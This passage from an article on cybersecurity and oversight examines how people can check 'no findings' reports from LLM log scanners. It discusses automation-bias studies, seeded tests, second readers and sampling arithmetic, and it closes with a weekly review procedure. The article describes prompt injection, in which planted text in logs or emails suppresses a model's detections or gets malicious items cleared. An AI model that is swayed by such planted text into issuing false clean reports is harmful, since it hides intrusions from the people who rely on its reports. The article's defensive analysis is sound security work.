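The program brings the second term close to 100% but doesn't affect the first, which is a serious limit if the scanner is itself a language model reading the same planted text. If the scanner normally detects 95% of problems and planted text suppresses 68% of those detections, as in the earlier example, it records about 30% of the problems. For the other 70%, the record contains no finding and the coverage record correctly shows that the scanner read every line, so the program prints "no findings". The report is as false as before, and the complete coverage record makes it more convincing.

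A conventional tool that detects 60% of problems (an invented figure) would find fewer than the model in a normal week but more in a week with planted text, because it matches patterns and reassuring text does not affect it. Attackers do have other ways to avoid known patterns. If the tool and the model write to the same record and neither can delete the other's findings, the report will contain at least 60% of the problems even when planted text misleads the model. The model can still add unusual cases that no pattern covers.

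This arrangement works only if an alarm from the tool stands even when the model reports nothing. In many pipelines, the model decides which of the tool's alarms to dismiss, so planted text can remove correct findings. A company that needs the model for this job could restrict it to minor alarms and send every serious one to a person. Where the model is the only scanner, the program should print more than "no findings". It could print that a language model read the log and reported nothing, and that no other tool examined it.

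## How human reviewers can check a clean report

Even when a report lists which tool examined which log, a person still has to decide whether to accept or question it. A trial at Microsoft suggests that what this person sees first strongly affects that decision.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) gave 167 security analysts a queue of 25 emails each, drawn from messages that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. In each queue, Bono deliberately attached a false "not malicious" verdict, with a plausible reason, to one malicious email. Analysts who saw the verdicts of Microsoft's AI agent missed this email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who worked without the agent.

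The order of the emails may explain part of the gap. The first group saw its emails in an order based on the agent's verdicts, which always put the mislabelled email among the last 20. The other group saw its emails in random order. Another group had the agent's order but not its verdicts, which could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but the main results don't include a miss rate for that group.

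However, the analysts who worked without the agent wrongly called 35% of the harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% for analysts who saw the agent's correct verdicts.

Bono concludes that analysts should skip the emails the agent has cleared, since analysts mostly agree with it anyway. Microsoft's product already closes such emails automatically, and the trial found that this saves a lot of time. But analysts who saw the agent's false verdict still caught 54% of the mislabelled emails, and those who didn't see it caught 83%, while automatic closure catches none. If planted text can affect the verdict, an attacker will want to use it to get his emails cleared, so it seems better to have someone check some of the cleared emails without seeing the verdict.

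### Deciding first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before accepting an aid's answer, such as having them record their own answer before they see the AI's.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right three-quarters of the time. On the questions it got wrong, people working alone chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw its suggestion and explanation from the start and 27% for people who had a forcing function.

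That 27% combines three designs. In one, people answered first and could then revise; in another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion; and in the third, they had to click to see it. The designs did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay. In all three, people stayed well below the 49% they managed alone.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* suggests that judging a case before seeing the AI's assessment helps only partly, because people may then change a correct answer to match the AI. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. In one case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Among people who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. But after the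 first group saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answer, only 43% were right, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who had seen the assessment from the start.

Many participants had therefore reached the right answer and then given it up. In a later experiment with 260 people and nine cases, judgements were also better before the wrong assessment than after it. An organisation that uses this method should keep the reviewer's first judgement on record and investigate any disagreement, even if the reviewer later changes his mind.

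Agreement between the reviewer and the AI is a harder problem. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 86 people decide whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, people decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs.

Answering before they saw the AI's answer made people less likely to accept wrong advice. But in about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, they had already made the same mistake, so nothing prompted them to look again. Including these cases, they ended up with the AI's wrong answer about 38% of the time, compared with 28% when they saw its answer from the start. A security team that investigates only disagreements would likewise miss a falsely clean report when the reviewer also finds nothing, so it also needs to recheck some of the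 cases where the reviewer and the AI agree.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer does not always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in overall scores between doctors who saw an AI's diagnosis first (85%) and those who gave their own first (82%). The AI in that trial was usually right, so the trial mostly tested whether people benefit from good advice. Doctors who went first took about a minute longer per case, but this difference was not statistically significant.

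The method also requires evidence that a person can judge without help. A picture of a meal takes seconds to examine, but the bicycle company's IT manager cannot form an opinion from 412,000 log lines before he opens the summary. He needs a few short views of the raw data, chosen in advance by someone other than the model.

### What reviewers think of the checks

Reviewers may resist this kind of work. Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, although the evidence for this is mixed. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simpler displays (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They said they were slightly less willing to use them (3.62 compared with 3.78), but that difference was not significant. Still, the less people trusted or liked a system, the better they tended to do when it was wrong.

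Other studies also suggest that reviewers' opinions are a poor way to choose between checks. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. A question about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental effort, but participants thought a question about what would happen if a step changed was more helpful. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking one, or even worse.

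*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a similar result from a study without AI. Doctors believed an exercise meant to reduce bias had helped them, but it did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

To examine the assumptions behind a clean report, a reviewer might ask, "What would have to be true for this to be right?" The IT manager could answer that the web log is complete and that nobody outside the company supplied the explanation for the unusual traffic, and he can check both. The question is adapted from writing tasks, so a team would need to test whether it helps with security reports.

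### Evidence that opens quickly

*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, which *AI Watchdog* cites, argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. In its five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking was the easier option. If so, a reviewer who ignores a citation may have judged, perhaps correctly, that opening it would take too long.

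Suppose a report clears 12 suspicious events and cites a record for each. If each citation links to the exact log lines and takes 30 seconds to check, checking all 12 takes six minutes. If the reviewer has to log in to another system and rebuild the search, at ten minutes per event, checking them takes two hours. A busy reviewer is likely to check all 12 only if the report has the links, even though the evidence is the same.

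In the university field study, Banstola and colleagues added the screenshots to their agent's reports only after analysts had begun using the agent. They concluded that making reports easy to verify did more to get analysts to use the agent than accuracy alone, and estimated that the heaviest users saved 30–50% of their time per ticket. But the study measured use and did not test whether analysts caught more errors. A screenshot may also make people confident enough to stop checking.

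Links to evidence help least when a report leaves something out. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and others, which involved 18 analysts and 50 real incidents and found that fully automatic summaries often left out critical details. If a report includes a statement that nothing happened, the link should open the search behind that statement so that the reviewer can widen it.

### Seeded test cases

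Reviewers rarely get real feedback on clean reports, but an organisation can create feedback by planting a known problem and checking who notices it. Airports do this with X-ray screeners. Software adds an image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag, then notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test. Screeners therefore see threats more often than real ones occur, which may counteract the tendency to miss rare things, and the airport can estimate how many threats each person misses.

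The false verdicts in Bono's trial were also seeded test cases. The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails from which the trial drew its queues, so ordinary accuracy figures would have hidden the problem of analysts accepting wrong verdicts. The trial could measure how often this happened only because it included altered verdicts.

A security team needs to test the pipeline and the reviewer separately, because the reviewer may see only the pipeline's summary. To test the pipeline, the team arranges a harmless event that should produce a finding, such as an authorised scan of the order-tracking page, and checks whether the report mentions it. To test the reviewer, a colleague removes the finding from a copy of the report and checks whether the reviewer discovers the event some other way. The colleague has to step in before the altered report goes to anyone else.

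Seeding carries a security risk because attackers already pass off intrusions as approved tests, and that story is more believable at a company that often runs tests. The company should keep the list of seeded events where outsiders cannot edit it and the reporting model cannot read it. The reviewer should look at the list only after recording a verdict.

A few tests give only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer misses problems. A reviewer who catches all 12 seeded problems in a year could still have a true miss rate as high as 22% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). A large SOC can combine results from many reviewers to get a precise figure, but the bicycle company would need several years. It would still find out quickly if its reviewer were missing half the seeded problems.

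Seeding is a good way to measure how often people miss problems, but there is less evidence that it helps them catch more. It could provide the immediate feedback that helped some of Shaw and Nave's participants, but those participants also earned money for correct answers.

### A second reader

A second signature helps only if the second reader catches what the first missed. If both read the same summary and it omits the theft, the second will almost certainly miss it too. The bicycle company's bookkeeper could countersign every Monday report without making it any safer. In Skitka's flight simulations, adding a second person made no significant difference either, even though both people could see the gauges.

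Evidence from a separate source helps more. The company that hosts the web shop can measure how much data the server sends without reading the log or the summary, so it might notice that the server sent far more than usual. Planted text in a web request would not change that measurement.

Even independent readers tend to fail on the same cases, as in breast-cancer screening. In a study by Kokje and colleagues, participants made their first decisions without seeing the AI's answer. They were wrong about 11% of the time on cases the AI got right and 26% of the time on cases it got wrong. A second reader who uses a different kind of evidence, such as network traffic instead of log text, may share fewer of the first reader's mistakes.

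A second AI model is cheaper than a second person, but it is not necessarily independent. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was supposed to analyse each case on its own before considering the doctor's answer, but its answers suggested that the doctor's had influenced it. To keep the second opinion independent, software should withhold the first reader's verdict until the second reader has recorded their own.

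Tsegai and colleagues' design in which a separate agent challenges each verdict still sent analysts 18.4% of the alerts, or about 229 of 1,247. That is a reasonable amount of work for the drop in missed attacks, but nobody had planted text in those alerts, and the figures don't include any mistakes the analysts might make.

### How many reports to re-check

Full re-checks from the raw records are slow, so most organisations can do them only for a sample. In the earlier invented example, planted text left 14 false reports among 994 clean ones. If a reviewer picks *n* of the 994 at random and each re-check is certain to expose a false report, then:

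**P(at least one found) ≈ 1 − (1 − n/994)¹⁴**

Each false report has an *n*/994 chance of being in the sample, and the reviewer finds nothing only if all 14 are outside it. Fifty re-checks give about a 51% chance of finding at least one, and 100 give about 77%. Reaching 95% takes about 190 re-checks, or nearly five working weeks at an hour each.

Re-checks can fail too. If each one catches a false report with probability *c*, the formula becomes:

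**P(at least one found) ≈ 1 − (1 − c × n/994)¹⁴**

The next table uses two values of *c* from Bono's trial. The values are for phishing emails, so they only illustrate how much the method of re-checking matters.

| How the reviewer re-checks | Chance of catching a false report | Re-checks needed for 95% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perfect re-check from raw records | 100% | about 190 |
| Raw records, without the AI's verdict | 83% | about 230 |
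| Raw records, with the AI's verdict | 54% | about 355 |
| AI summary only, with the problem omitted | 0% | no number is enough |

A company that rereads 300 summaries a year can honestly report 300 re-checks and have learned nothing about omitted intrusions.

A 95% chance of finding at least one false report is also a modest target. A sample of 190 would contain fewer than three of the 14 false reports on average, so about 11 would remain outside it. The sample is mainly meant to show whether the pipeline is failing. If it is, the company has to check the remaining reports. Finding no false reports in the sample is weak evidence that every report is right. If only one of 981 clean reports were false, as in the example without planted text, a reviewer would need to re-check 932 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

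Choosing which reports to re-check by risk can greatly reduce the work. Suppose 200 of the 994 clean reports cover systems that outsiders can reach, and these include ten of the 14 false ones. Re-checking about 52 reports in that group without error gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false report. If the guess about risk is wrong and the group contains only three false reports, roughly its proportional share, the chance falls to about 59%. That is still no worse than the roughly 53% chance from spreading 52 re-checks over all 994 reports.

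Signs of risk include exposure to outsiders, a conventional tool's alarm that the model dismissed, and a benign verdict that depends on a claim of approval in the material itself. Liu and Gao would check that kind of claim first. Some re-checks should still be random, because reviewers who followed a fixed rule would never examine the reports it left out.

Sampling whole reports works poorly for a small company. If the IT manager re-checks one weekly report a month, he has only a 23% chance of re-checking any particular false report. He would do better to check a small part of the raw evidence every week.

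### Guidance and law

Official and professional guidance usually recommends human involvement but gives less detail about what the person should do. The Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026) recommends human approval before AI tools run code or make high-impact changes such as erasing data. It also recommends limiting the tools' access, training staff, and including AI systems in penetration tests.

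This advice would stop some hijacked agents, but a clean report may not count as a high-impact change. An organisation that follows the advice could require approval to delete a file but not to close an investigation. The report builder's principle of treating a green status as an action would close this gap.

OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for agentic applications includes the exploitation of people's trust in agents. An attacker who influences what an agent writes can use the reader's trust to get a bad decision approved.

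Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls "automation bias". They must also be able to interpret the output and to disregard or override it.

These duties probably do not cover the bicycle company's report. They apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and a tool that summarises a web shop's logs does not obviously fit any of the listed uses. The list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act's recitals exclude components meant solely for cybersecurity. A product that also evaluated employees' behaviour could fall under another entry. After this year's amendments, the high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

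Teaching reviewers about automation bias also has limited value, since explaining automation errors in advance did not reduce omissions in Skitka's study. A company could train its staff and require a signature, but still give the reviewer nothing to check.

The evidence for the practices varies:

| Practice | Evidence that it helps people catch errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's verdict | Measured benefit outside security, with some failures | More time and probably more false alarms |
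| Evidence that is quick to check | Measured benefit outside security | Work to build the links |
| Seeded test cases | Good for measuring misses; effect on later performance less certain | Staff time and possible confusion with real attacks |
| Second reader with separate evidence | Supported mainly by reasoning about shared errors | A second person or data source |
| Re-checks of a sample | Supported by the arithmetic, if the re-check uses raw records | Often an hour or more per report |
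| General approval and training | Mostly recommended; weak against omissions | Low, which may explain its popularity |

### A procedure for Monday morning

The IT manager can combine the better-supported practices into a procedure that takes about half an hour a week, if the company has set up the conventional tools and the coverage record described earlier. This procedure is untested.

1. Before opening the report, he looks at three short views that the model did not write: large reads from the customer database, changed files on the server, and the number of requests to each page of the shop. He writes down "clean", "unsure" or "problem", with a reason.
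2. He opens the report and compares its status with his note. If they differ, he investigates, and he leaves the original note unchanged.
3. He reads the coverage record. If a log is missing or incomplete, he does not sign the report as clean.
4. He looks up every claim that an activity was approved, tested or already checked in a list that outsiders cannot edit. If the activity is not on the list, he treats it as unexplained.
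5. Even if everything agrees, he picks one page or system at random and reads an hour of its raw log.
6. He records what he opened and what he did not, then signs. The insurer receives this record along with the report.

Once a month, the hosting company runs a harmless test on a date the reviewer does not know. After he signs that week's report, the company tells him what it did.

In the week of the theft, the database view would have shown a large read that he could not explain. He would have written "unsure" before seeing the green status and had a reason to open the order-tracking page's log.
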